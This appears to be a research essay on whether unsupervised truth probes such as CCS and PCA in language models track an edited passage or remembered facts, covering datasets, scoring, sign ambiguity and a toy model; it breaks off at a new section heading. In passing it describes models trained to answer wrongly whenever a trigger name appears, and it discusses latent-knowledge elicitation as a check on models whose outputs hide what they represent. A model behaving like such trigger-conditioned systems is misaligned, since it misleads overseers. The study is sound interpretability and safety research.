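# Do unsupervised truth directions follow the passage or the model's memory when the two conflict?

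## Edited passages, remembered facts and truth directions

A language model that answers a question about a passage can draw on the passage itself or on facts stored in its weights during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge body of text. The two sources usually agree, so researchers who want to tell them apart edit the passage. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took a passage about the declaration of war on Germany and replaced Germany with Taiwan, so that the passage read "The United States declared war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917". When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model in their illustration still answers Germany, which it learned in pretraining, rather than Taiwan, which the edited passage supports.

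This kind of editing is called entity substitution. Taiwan is the passage answer, which is the answer supported by the text given to the model. Germany is the memory answer, which is the answer the model gives without a passage. Examples where the two answers match are called consistent data, and examples where they differ are called conflict data.

Since about 2022 researchers have looked for a truth direction, a line through a model's internal states along which true statements fall towards one end and false ones towards the other. Some methods find such a line without true/false labels. If a model reads the edited passage and then the claim that the United States fought Taiwan, the claim might fall towards the true end, because the passage supports it, or towards the false end, because it contradicts what the model learned in pretraining. Nobody seems to have run this test in full on entity-substituted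 passages, comparing the main methods and scoring each against both the passage's answer and the remembered one. Most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

### How researchers build the passages

Longpre and colleagues automated the editing. Their software keeps only questions whose answer is a named entity (a person, date, number, organisation or location) and replaces every mention of that entity in the passage with a substitute. The table shows four ways to choose the substitute, using a passage about the gates of heaven where the original answer is Saint Peter. The last two columns come from human graders, who judged whether the substitute fitted the sentence grammatically and then marked the words that answered the question.

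| Substitution | Source of the substitute | Replaces "Saint Peter" | Fits the sentence | Graders mark the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
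| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| None (original passage) | | | 98% | 91% |

Alias substitution replaces the answer with another name for the same thing, so it creates no conflict. It shows how much a change of wording alone disrupts a model. Type swaps deliberately produce nonsense. Corpus and popularity substitutions are the useful ones here, but they are also noisy. On corpus substitutions, graders marked something other than the intended answer nearly a fifth of the time, about twice as often as on unedited passages. Scoring a truth direction against the passage answer includes that noise in the score.

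An edit can also go wrong by leaving the true value visible elsewhere in the prompt. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced numbers, often years, in retrieved passages but at first left the passage titles unchanged. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then have a body that placed the games in 2029. A model that answered 2016 might have read it in the title, but the scoring counted the answer as memory. Depending on the model, 31% to 95% of the answers first labelled as memory had the true value still visible in a title or in the question. Fixing this roughly halved the measured rates.

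### The memorization ratio

To measure how often a model falls back on memory, Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions it had answered correctly with the original passage. They then counted its answers after the edit. Let *p_o* be the share of original answers and *p_s* the share of substitute answers. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s).

Suppose 200 questions pass the filter, and after the edit the model gives the original answer on 30, the substitute on 90 and something else on 80. Then *p_o* is 0.15, *p_s* is 0.45, and the ratio is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, which excludes the 80 other answers. A model with counts of 3, 9 and 188 would also get 0.25, even though the edit made it give some other answer to nearly every question, so the ratio should be reported with the count of other answers.

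The filter also can't establish that the model had stored the fact, because the original passage was in the prompt and the model may have copied "Germany" from it. Later studies avoid this problem by first asking the question without a passage, as the definition of a memory answer requires.

In early experiments, Longpre and colleagues used T5, a Google model that they trained further on question answering. Its ratio was 29.5% on questions from that training and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared there. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

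### How models answer now

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran a simpler version of the test on 31 open-weight models, from GPT-2 and Pythia to Qwen3 and Ministral-3. A typical prompt falsely states that London is the capital of Poland, then asks for Poland's capital. They built 47,299 such prompts about capitals and smaller sets on five other relations, including book authors and official languages.

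Larger models gave the memory answer more often. Across all models and relations, the rank correlation between size and the rate of memory answers was 0.53, but the trend varied a good deal by family and reversed for Pythia on company headquarters. Part of the trend arises because small models have memorized fewer facts. Without any conflicting statement, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models named none of the book authors correctly, so they had no memory answer to give.

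In 17 of the 31 models, the rate of memory answers also varied with how often a country's name appears in ordinary text. Pythia-12B gave the memory answer for 11% of prompts about the least frequently named tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most frequently named tenth. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such trend. This may mean little for the 14B model, because its rate of memory answers was at most 2.4% in every frequency band, which left little room for a trend.

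Training after pretraining lowered the rate of memory answers by about 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by about 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3. All 31 models gave passage answers more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) supporting the false claim replaced the single bare sentence.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer 0.0% of the time in a plain question-and-answer format, but 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". The weights and the false statement were the same in both cases, so the passage does not erase the remembered capital, although the first format alone would suggest that it does.

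Results are similar when real passages are edited. Abbas and colleagues found memory answers in 1.2% of decided cases for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tried and in 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B reached 15.7%. The rate also depended on the size of the edit. For the 14B model, it was 8.5% when the false year was two to five years from the true one and 17.6% when it was more than a century away. In about a quarter of its records, the 14B model gave both the passage's value and the true one and wrote that the source looked wrong, a response the scoring had not been designed to handle.

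Frontier models also tend to follow the text. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, on facts that every model had first answered correctly without a document. A language model wrote the false documents in full, rather than substituting entities in existing ones. The models mostly adopted the document's answer, except on one benchmark of openly absurd claims, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. False rules taught through worked examples have a similar effect. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the real rule in 55% of decided cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14%.

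The outputs mostly follow the passage, but this does not show that a truth direction marks the passage answer as true. In 220 cases tested by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the true value with no passage, yet in 191 of them it gave the edited passage's value when the passage was present. The output gave no sign that the fact was still in the weights. Word probabilities did not help either, since with the passage in the prompt, a model's confidence in the value it gave separated memory answers from passage answers no better than chance in five of the six models. Abbas and colleagues did not look at internal states, which might hold more information. Luo and colleagues found a milder gap of this kind between written reasoning and final answers. For Gemini and the two open-weight models, the conflict came up considerably more often in the reasoning than in the answers given to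 the user.

### What a truth direction is

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in a mid-sized model. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number, so each statement the model processes has a position in that space.

A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to those points. It multiplies each of a point's numbers by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers usually fit one by running true and false statements through the model, recording the activations at one layer, and looking for weights that put the true statements on one side of the threshold. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier from Bürger and colleagues (2024) sorted true from false statements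 with 94% accuracy using the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the two groups as separated by a flat surface, with the truth direction as the line at right angles to it.

Fitting a probe does not change the model, and *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) compares the probe to a measuring instrument. The paper reports that a model's activations contain information about which words a speaker stresses that the model does not give when asked. Something similar may be true of knowledge conflicts. *MemoReason* (2026) cites work by Tighidet and colleagues (2024) in which activations predicted whether a model would use the passage or its memory. That result does not show which answer a truth direction would mark as true.

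A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested one alternative, the likelihood of the text. Truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95 on their statements about the meanings of Spanish words, and at −0.89 on the negated versions. Probes trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did well on the original statements but scored below chance on some sets where likelihood was negatively correlated with truth. The original statements alone therefore could not have shown whether a probe had found a truth direction or a likelihood direction.

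In consistent data, the passage always supports the same claim that the model learned in pretraining, so a direction that tracks either the passage or the model's memory will score well. Only data where the two conflict can show which one the direction tracks.

### Doing without labels

An ordinary probe needs someone to label which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid relying on such labels. They argued that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and that one trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors the raters cannot catch. Where people cannot judge the answers, they cannot supply reliable labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates the worry in terms from Christiano and colleagues (2021). We would like a "direct translator", which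 reports what the model represents, but may get a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence.

Unsupervised methods replace labels with contrast pairs, which are two copies of one input that differ only in the verdict at the end. For the edited passage, both copies would contain the text about Taiwan and a question such as whether the United States declared war on Taiwan, but one would end in "Yes" and the other in "No". One of the two must be right, and a method can use that fact without knowing which. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the two copies confident and opposite verdicts. The principal-component method (PCA) takes the direction along which the differences between the copies vary most.

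Burns and colleagues also have the best-known example of a probe and a model's output diverging. When they put a string of wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prefix had little effect on most of their models. A prefix of correct answers also had much the same effect as the wrong ones, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the prompt rather than its falsehood. The result also depended on where they measured it. CCS stayed accurate on activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the decoder, which writes the answer.

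A third method, the mass-mean direction, requires labels, although it is often grouped with the unsupervised methods. It runs from the average activation of false statements to the average activation of true ones, so computing it requires knowing which statements are true. Marks and Tegmark present it as a simple alternative that requires no optimisation, which may be why it gets grouped with the unsupervised methods. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) classes CCS as unsupervised and mass-mean as a difference between labelled groups. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) also builds its own direction from the difference between groups of labelled claims.

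Fitting a mass-mean direction to edited passages requires someone to label the claim about Taiwan "true" or "false", which builds in a choice between the passage and the model's memory. With CCS or PCA, nobody makes that choice beforehand. Mass-mean can avoid it only by taking its labels from consistent data, where the passage and the model's memory agree.

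## Building the contrast pairs and scoring them against both answers

Earlier studies provide methods for nearly every step of the missing experiment. An experimenter would choose questions the model can answer from memory, put an original or edited passage before each one, propose an answer, and record the model's activations after "Yes" and after "No". The experimenter would then label each proposed answer twice, once for whether it matches the passage and once for whether it matches the model's memory.

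### Keeping only facts the model remembers

Changing Germany to Taiwan in the passage creates a conflict only if the model has learned that the answer is Germany. Otherwise, finding that a direction marks Taiwan as true doesn't show that the direction follows the passage over the model's memory.

Researchers building these datasets often assume they know the model's memory answer. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained T5 models to give two answers to each question, one from the passage and one from memory. They used the dataset's original answer as the memory answer, assuming the model had learned at least some of these facts in pretraining. In one example, the question is about the guy on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, and the dataset's answer is Jonathan Cheban. But the trained model gave Scott Disick as its memory answer when the passage named Cheban, and Kanye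 West when the edited passage named Jason Momoa. Scoring a direction against Cheban as the memory answer would therefore use an answer the model did not give from memory with either passage.

To find facts the models already knew, Luo and colleagues started with 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health. A language model screened out eight, mostly by checking whether each question had a wrong option that could support a believable document. Each of the five models under study then answered the remaining 142 questions repeatedly with no document. The researchers kept the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

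*Task Matters* (2025) uses a stricter test. It counts a fact as known only if the model gives the same answer under every wording of the question and also rejects the conflicting alternatives. Rejection matters here because the contrast pairs will ask about Taiwan as well as Germany, and "No" is the model's remembered answer about Taiwan only if the model gives that answer without a passage.

A strict filter leaves fewer questions, probably those whose answers the model has memorized most strongly. A truth direction may behave differently on facts the model has memorized only weakly.

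### From a passage to a pair of activations

Each surviving question gets an original passage and an edited one. Aharoni and colleagues also pair each question with an empty passage and a random one, and their test set has 1,365 questions in all four forms. The empty passage would make a good control because a direction that tracks memory should still separate Germany from Taiwan, while one that tracks the passage has no information to separate them.

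The experimenter then adds a candidate, or proposed answer. After the edited passage, the experimenter might ask whom the United States fought in the First World War, propose Taiwan, and ask whether that is correct. One copy of the prompt ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The prompt should not include a phrase like "according to the passage", because that would specify which source the model should use.

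Three candidate answers are worth trying with each passage: the original entity (Germany), the substitute (Taiwan), and a third entity that neither the passage nor memory supports, such as Peru. Three candidates, two passages and two verdicts make 12 inputs per question, or 1,032 inputs for 86 questions. The third entity also needs checking, since Austria-Hungary, for example, would be a bad choice. The United States declared war on it in December 1917, and the model may remember that.

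Burns and colleagues record the activation at the last token of each copy, at one layer. When they use encoder activations from a model with a separate encoder and decoder, they put the verdict in the encoder input along with the question, because the two copies would otherwise be identical there. Some other probes use the activation at the last token of the question, before any verdict. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, warn against comparing the two kinds of probe directly, because they use different activations.

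The two copies differ in their wording as well as in whether the verdict is right. Only the second difference is of interest, so Burns and colleagues average all the "Yes" activations, average all the "No" activations, and subtract each average from its own group:

h⁺ = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

h⁻ = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ(x⁺) is the activation for a copy that ends in "Yes", and μ⁺ is the average activation over all such copies. The second line uses the corresponding terms for "No". Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they consider less essential. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the wording difference as the most salient feature of the pair before normalization.

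The averages have to cover both supported and unsupported candidates. If they were computed only over the Taiwan pairs on edited passages, the passage would support Taiwan in every pair. Whatever part of the activation marks a supported claim would then be roughly constant, and subtracting the average would remove it along with the effect of the wording.

To score a pair with a direction θ, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, project both activations onto the direction and take the difference:

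t = θ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

If θ points towards the true end, a high *t* means that the direction marks the candidate as true.

### Two labels for every pair

Let *s_c* be +1 if the passage supports the candidate and −1 otherwise. Let *s_m* be +1 if the candidate is the memory answer and −1 otherwise.

| Passage | Candidate | *s_c* (passage) | *s_m* (memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Germany) | Germany | +1 | +1 |
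| Original (Germany) | Taiwan | −1 | −1 |
| Original (Germany) | Peru | −1 | −1 |
| Edited (Taiwan) | Germany | −1 | +1 |
| Edited (Taiwan) | Taiwan | +1 | −1 |
| Edited (Taiwan) | Peru | −1 | −1 |

The memory label depends only on the candidate, while the passage label also depends on whether the passage was edited. The two labels differ only in the Germany and Taiwan rows for the edited passage. The Peru row for that passage is also conflict data because the passage answer and the memory answer differ, but both labels mark Peru as false.

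Each label can also coincide with a less interesting property. The edit replaces every mention of Germany, so on the edited passage *s_c* also matches which name appears in the text. Choosing a third entity from the passage would help separate support from mention. In an example from *DisentQA*, the question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania, and the edited passage lists Brazil's neighbours as Poland, Slovakia, Hungary and four others. Poland appears in the passage but is not the answer it supports. A direction that grouped Poland with Brazil would probably be tracking mention rather than support.

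The memory label is similarly confounded with likelihood. Germany is a more likely word than Taiwan in a text about 1917, and Marks and Tegmark showed how easily likelihood can be mistaken for truth. Testing a false but plausible third entity, such as Spain, partly checks for this.

### Why the two scores sum to one

Consider only the edited passages, and only Germany and Taiwan as candidates. In every pair *s_m* = −*s_c*. The AUROC against the passage answer is the chance that a random Taiwan pair scores above a random Germany pair, with ties counting as half. The AUROC against the memory answer is the chance that a random Germany pair scores above a random Taiwan pair. Together these cover every possibility, so

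AUROC_c + AUROC_m = 1.

The passage and memory labels are opposites, so a direction that scores 0.8 against the passage answer must score 0.2 against the memory answer, and reporting the second score adds no information. This holds for any method at any layer, even for a direction chosen at random.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) derives the same identity for a game in which a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. Across 751 combinations of set-up and layer, the measured values differed from it by at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Jayabahu treats this as a check on the code. Mallen and colleagues avoid the duplication by reporting one number. They trained models to give systematically wrong answers when the name Bob appeared in the prompt and correct answers for Alice. For some tests, they scored probes only on questions where the two characters'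 answers differ, so 1 means full agreement with Alice and 0 means full agreement with Bob.

### A direction without a sign

PCA finds a line but doesn't determine which end corresponds to true claims. CCS has much the same problem. Reversing its direction turns every probability *p* into 1 − *p*, and if the two probabilities in each pair already add to one, the CCS loss stays the same. Mallen and colleagues call this sign ambiguity. Either method can sort claims into two groups without identifying which group is true.

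The ambiguous sign of a direction is a nuisance in most studies, but on edited passages with two candidate answers it determines whether the direction appears to follow the passage or the model's memory. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.9 against the passage answer into 0.1, and so does scoring it against the memory answer instead. A direction could separate every Germany pair from every Taiwan pair without showing which answer it marks as true.

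Researchers usually use the correct answers to decide which group to call true and which to call false. Burns and colleagues try both ways on the test set and keep the more accurate one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call this step truth-disambiguation in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also reports the better of the two results, and Canavan and colleagues choose the sign that gives the higher AUROC. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes CCS probes as unsupervised in training but supervised in evaluation.

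Choosing a direction's sign so that its AUROC is at least 0.5 against a set of labels is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the activations separate true from false at all. When the passage and the model's memory conflict, however, the choice of labels determines which one the direction appears to follow. Suppose a direction has an AUROC of 0.1 against the passage answer and 0.9 against the memory answer. A researcher who chooses the sign by the passage answer reverses the direction and reports 0.9 for the passage. A colleague who chooses it by the memory answer leaves the direction alone and reports 0.9 for memory. Neither could have reported less than 0.5 for the answer used to choose the sign.

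Keeping the better sign also inflates the scores of weak directions. On 100 test pairs, a probe that guesses at random would average about 54% accuracy with the better sign. Mallen and colleagues cite Roger (2023), who found that some probes with random weights reached a high AUROC through this choice alone, so they gave their random baseline the same advantage.

Choosing the layer that scores best against one answer also tilts the result towards that answer. Mallen and colleagues use held-out data of the same kind as the training data to choose the earliest layer whose advantage over chance is at least 95% of the best layer's. For edited passages, the equivalent would be to choose the layer using consistent data.

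### Making the two answers distinguishable

An experimenter can resolve the ambiguity by fixing the sign on consistent data, by mixing consistent data with conflict data, or by adding the third candidate. The table shows how the last two methods change the scores. Each cell gives the AUROC against the passage answer and then against the memory answer, for a direction that tracks one label perfectly or for its reverse. Every passage and candidate in a column contributes the same number of pairs.

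| Direction | Edited passages, two candidates | Original and edited passages, two candidates | Edited passages, three candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the passage | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Tracks the passage, reversed | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.75 |
| Tracks memory | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 |
| Tracks memory, reversed | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.75 and 0 |

In the first column, a direction that tracks the passage has the same scores as a reversed direction that tracks memory. In the other two columns, all four directions have different scores.

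**Fixing the sign on consistent data.** On the original passage both labels mark Germany as true, so choosing the sign there favours neither source. The experimenter then keeps that sign for the edited passages. An AUROC of 0.1 against the passage answer now means that the direction mostly puts Germany at the end where it previously put answers that both sources supported. Mallen and colleagues do this with labelled examples from the probe's training data. The method needs some labels, so it is no longer fully unsupervised, but supplying them doesn't require choosing between the passage and memory.

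The procedure assumes that the direction means the same thing on both kinds of passage, and it can't be used if the experimenter has only conflict data. Mallen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose the sign in one test, where they fitted unsupervised probes on all their examples together. Doing that on edited passages would amount to choosing the memory answer in advance.

**Mixing consistent and conflict data.** With equal numbers of original and edited passages and two candidates, each of the four combinations of passage label and memory label makes up a quarter of the pairs, so the two labels are uncorrelated. A direction that tracks the passage scores 0.5 against the memory answer and either 1 or 0 against the passage answer, depending on its sign. The score further from 0.5 therefore shows which source the direction tracks, even when the sign is unknown. The sign is still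 needed to tell whether the direction marks that source's answers as true or false.

Farquhar and colleagues used this kind of design with film reviews. They inserted a line saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was chosen at random, so it matched the review's sentiment only about half the time. They then scored the same probes against both the sentiment and Alice's opinion.

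Consistent data can also be added to the set used to fit the direction. This may change the direction a method finds, while mixing the test set only changes what we can learn from the scores about a direction already found. A fair comparison of fitting sets would use the same number of pairs in each. Jayabahu's mixed probes had about twice as many training examples as the others, so Jayabahu does not attribute their better scores to the mixture alone.

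The contrast pairs can also include a third candidate, Peru, which comes from neither the passage nor the model's memory. Studies of model outputs already use such a category. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), for example, classifies answers as coming from memory, from the context or from neither. A direction that tracks the passage should put Taiwan at one end and both Germany and Peru at the other, while one that tracks memory should separate Germany from the other two. If unsupported claims do group together, the candidate that stands apart shows which source the direction tracks, and its position shows which end represents "true", even without consistent data.

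Burns and colleagues suggest a related way to fix the sign without labels, which they describe as possible in principle if the model can handle statements joined with "and". If two statements fall into opposite groups, the statement that joins them should be false, so the group it falls into is the false one. The claim that the United States fought both Germany and Taiwan would serve the same purpose as the claim about Peru, since neither the passage nor the model's memory supports it.

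The third candidate unbalances the labels. On edited passages with three candidates, two of every three claims are false, whether scored against the passage or the model's memory, whereas Burns and colleagues balanced their data. Balance might matter because, as Canavan and colleagues explain, if every claim in the training set is false, every "Yes" copy is wrong and every "No" copy is right, so subtracting each group's average should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording.

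Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA got worse on school mathematics problems when the training set contained only correct solutions, as expected. With only incorrect solutions, both methods did about as well as on balanced data or better, which the researchers call surprising. The effect of a two-to-one imbalance is therefore hard to predict.

Reweighting the pairs cannot fix this if they all come from edited passages. Balancing both labels would require Germany and Taiwan to each make up half the data, leaving none for Peru. It is probably safer to fit the direction on a balanced mixture with two candidates and use Peru only for scoring.

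### A toy model with two features

A small invented example makes the geometry easier to follow. Suppose the activation contains one feature for what the passage supports and one for what the model remembers. After the averages have been subtracted, the "Yes" activation is

h = s_c · a · u_c + s_m · b · u_m

and the "No" activation is −h. Here *u_c* and *u_m* are directions of length one at right angles to each other, and *a* and *b* set the strength of the two features. Let *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements from any model.

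Each "Yes" activation is now a point with two coordinates, the first along *u_c* and the second along *u_m*. On the original passage, Germany is at (3, 2) and Taiwan at (−3, −2). On the edited passage, Taiwan is at (3, −2) and Germany at (−3, 2). The score of a pair is 2θ · h, because the "No" activation is the negative of the "Yes" activation.

On the edited points alone, scoring along *u_c* gives Taiwan 6 and Germany −6, and scoring along −*u_m*, the reversed memory feature, gives Taiwan 4 and Germany −4. Both directions have an AUROC of 1 against the passage answer. They differ on the original passage, where *u_c* gives Germany 6 and −*u_m* gives it −4. Choosing the sign on the original passage therefore turns −*u_m* back into *u_m*, which has an AUROC of 0 against the passage answer on edited passages.

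A direction can also combine the two features. The line through the two edited points runs along 3*u_c* − 2*u_m*. Scaled to length one, this direction gives Taiwan about 7.2 and Germany about −7.2 on the edited passage. Germany scores only about 2.8 on the original passage, so the sign is much less secure there. If *a* and *b* were equal, that score would be zero, and the original passage could not determine the sign.

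Peru would be at (−3, −2) and score about −2.8, between Taiwan and Germany. Its presence would give AUROCs of 1 against the passage answer and 0 against memory, where a direction that tracked only the passage would give 1 and 0.25. The third candidate can therefore expose a direction that combines the features. (Including Peru when computing the averages would shift every score by the same amount and leave the AUROCs unchanged.)

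Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, point out that the real activations for the two copies of a pair also share features, which the toy model leaves out by making one copy the exact opposite of the other. Features also need not be at right angles to each other, and when they aren't, the direction that best separates true from false can differ from the direction in which an activation moves when its truth value changes.

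Schouten and Bloem reproduced an earlier result in which truth and polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) occupy a shared subspace. This is some precedent for two features side by side, but it does not establish that passage support and memory are arranged in the same way. Also, the passage feature is stronger in the toy model only by assumption. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the combined direction would take its sign from memory instead.

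## What contrast-consistent search selects

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction that gives the two copies of each pair confident and opposite verdicts. On edited passages, a direction that tracks the passage could do this, and so could one that tracks the model's memory. Which one CCS returns depends on the details of its loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

### The two loss terms

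Burns and colleagues begin with the centred activations h⁺ and h⁻ and turn each into a probability:

p⁺ = σ(θ · h⁺ + b)

p⁻ = σ(θ · h⁻ + b)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, θ is the direction, and b is a constant known as the bias. The first probability is for "Yes" being right and the second for "No" being right. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

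consistency loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add to one. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the confidence loss penalizes that answer. It is 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5, and zero only if one of them is zero. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability p⁺ of 0.9 and "No" a probability p⁻ of 0.2. The consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. Burns and colleagues get a single verdict by averaging p⁺ with 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 here, and comparing the result with 0.5.

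Each contrast-consistent search (CCS) probe was trained ten times from random starting points, and the run with the lowest loss was kept. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment for bias towards one label, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

Burns and colleagues expected this to work because a claim and its denial cannot both be true, and they thought few features in a language model other than truth would have that property. With edited passages, at least two features have it, agreement with the passage and agreement with the model's memory. The passage about Taiwan supports either the claim that the United States fought Taiwan or its denial, but not both, and the same is true of the model's memory.

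### The loss on the toy model

In the toy model with two features, the passage feature has strength 3, the memory feature has strength 2, and each "No" activation is the exact negative of the "Yes" activation. Without a bias term, a direction that gives the "Yes" copy a score of z gives the "No" copy −z. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 for any z, every direction has a consistency loss of zero. Only the confidence loss, σ(−|z|)², can differ between directions, and it shrinks as the scores move away from zero.

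A unit-length direction along the passage feature gives |z| = 3 for every pair, so the loss is σ(−3)², or about 0.0022. Along the memory feature, |z| is 2 and the loss is about 0.014. The table also includes the direction that combines the two features.

| Direction (length one) | Loss on edited passages only | Loss on equal numbers of original and edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| Passage feature | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
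| Memory feature | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Combined (3*u_c* − 2*u_m*) | 0.0007 | 0.020 |

Among directions of this length, the passage feature has the lowest loss on the mixture. On edited passages alone, the combined direction has the lowest loss because it passes through both points. If the memory feature had strength 3 and the passage feature had strength 2, the first two rows would swap. The formula does not refer to passages, memory or truth.

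CCS does not fix the length of θ at one. At length ten, the losses for the passage and memory features are both below 10⁻¹⁷, so the difference between them is negligible. Training can therefore get close to zero loss along either feature, and the initial θ determines which.

Plain gradient descent on the mixture repeatedly moves θ a small step in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. If the passage component of the starting direction is more than two-thirds the size of its memory component, every step increases the passage component and shrinks the memory component. Otherwise the opposite happens. About 63% of random starts therefore end at the passage feature and 37% at the memory feature. Keeping the best of ten runs would nearly always select the passage feature, because the loss falls faster along it. So a single run of CCS could follow either source, while the best of ten would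 follow the more salient one, which accounts for more of the variation in the activations.

In real activations, the two copies of a pair share features, such as the topic of the question, and a direction along one of these features moves both probabilities the same way. The consistency term penalises such directions, but it seems to contribute less than expected. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one term removed, using five datasets on which CCS did well. With only the confidence term, average accuracy was 81% to 100%, close to the 87% to 100% of full CCS. With only the consistency term, it was 60% to 70%.

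The confidence term is meant to stop the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Schouten and Bloem prevented this in other ways, by fixing the length of θ and excluding directions in which the data do not vary. Accuracy with the consistency term alone was still only 58% to 77%, so the confidence term must do something else as well. They found that it pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. On film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance (1 would mean the same direction, and two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0).

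This pull helps when truth is the most salient difference within the pairs and hurts otherwise. Schouten and Bloem found a naturally occurring case of the harm in COPA, a dataset that asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event. After "The host served dinner to his guests", one option might be that the guests went hungry and another that they were gracious. Schouten and Bloem recast CCS as an eigenvalue problem and found that the direction with the strongest contrast tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant. The direction with the next strongest contrast picked the right option 70% of the time. Over 30 random starts, the accuracy of CCS ranged from 51% to 68%, with a median of 55%.

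### Any property of the question will fit

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond two features to any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If h(q) is 1 when question q has the property and 0 when it does not, then a probe that outputs h(q) for the "Yes" copy and 1 − h(q) for the "No" copy has a loss of exactly zero and sorts the questions by that property. The proof substitutes these values into the two loss terms. For edited passages, "the passage supports the candidate" and "the candidate is the memory answer" are both properties of this kind.

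Their second theorem covers probes whose loss is above zero. Given any probe and any way of sorting the questions into two groups, we can build a new probe by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe's verdict disagrees with the sorting. This only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so its square stays the same. The new probe sorts the questions in the chosen way.

This works only if the confidence loss is changed, because the original formula rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. A pair with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3 has a confidence loss of 0.01, but after the replacement the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.7 and the loss rises to 0.49. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which the replacement doesn't change. The original formula also makes 0.4 the best constant answer, rather than 0.5.

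The theorems establish that probes with equal loss exist. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, they don't establish that training would find these probes or that a linear probe could match their outputs. For example, a linear probe probably can't separate questions with an even number of letters from the rest using a model's activations, and if it can't, the theorem has no practical consequence for that property. Passage support and memory are more plausible candidates for what a probe could find, since models can answer from either one depending on how the prompt is worded. The theorems do show that the form of the loss alone doesn't guarantee that CCS will find what the model remembers, or that it will find what the passage supports.

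### Inserted words and a stated opinion

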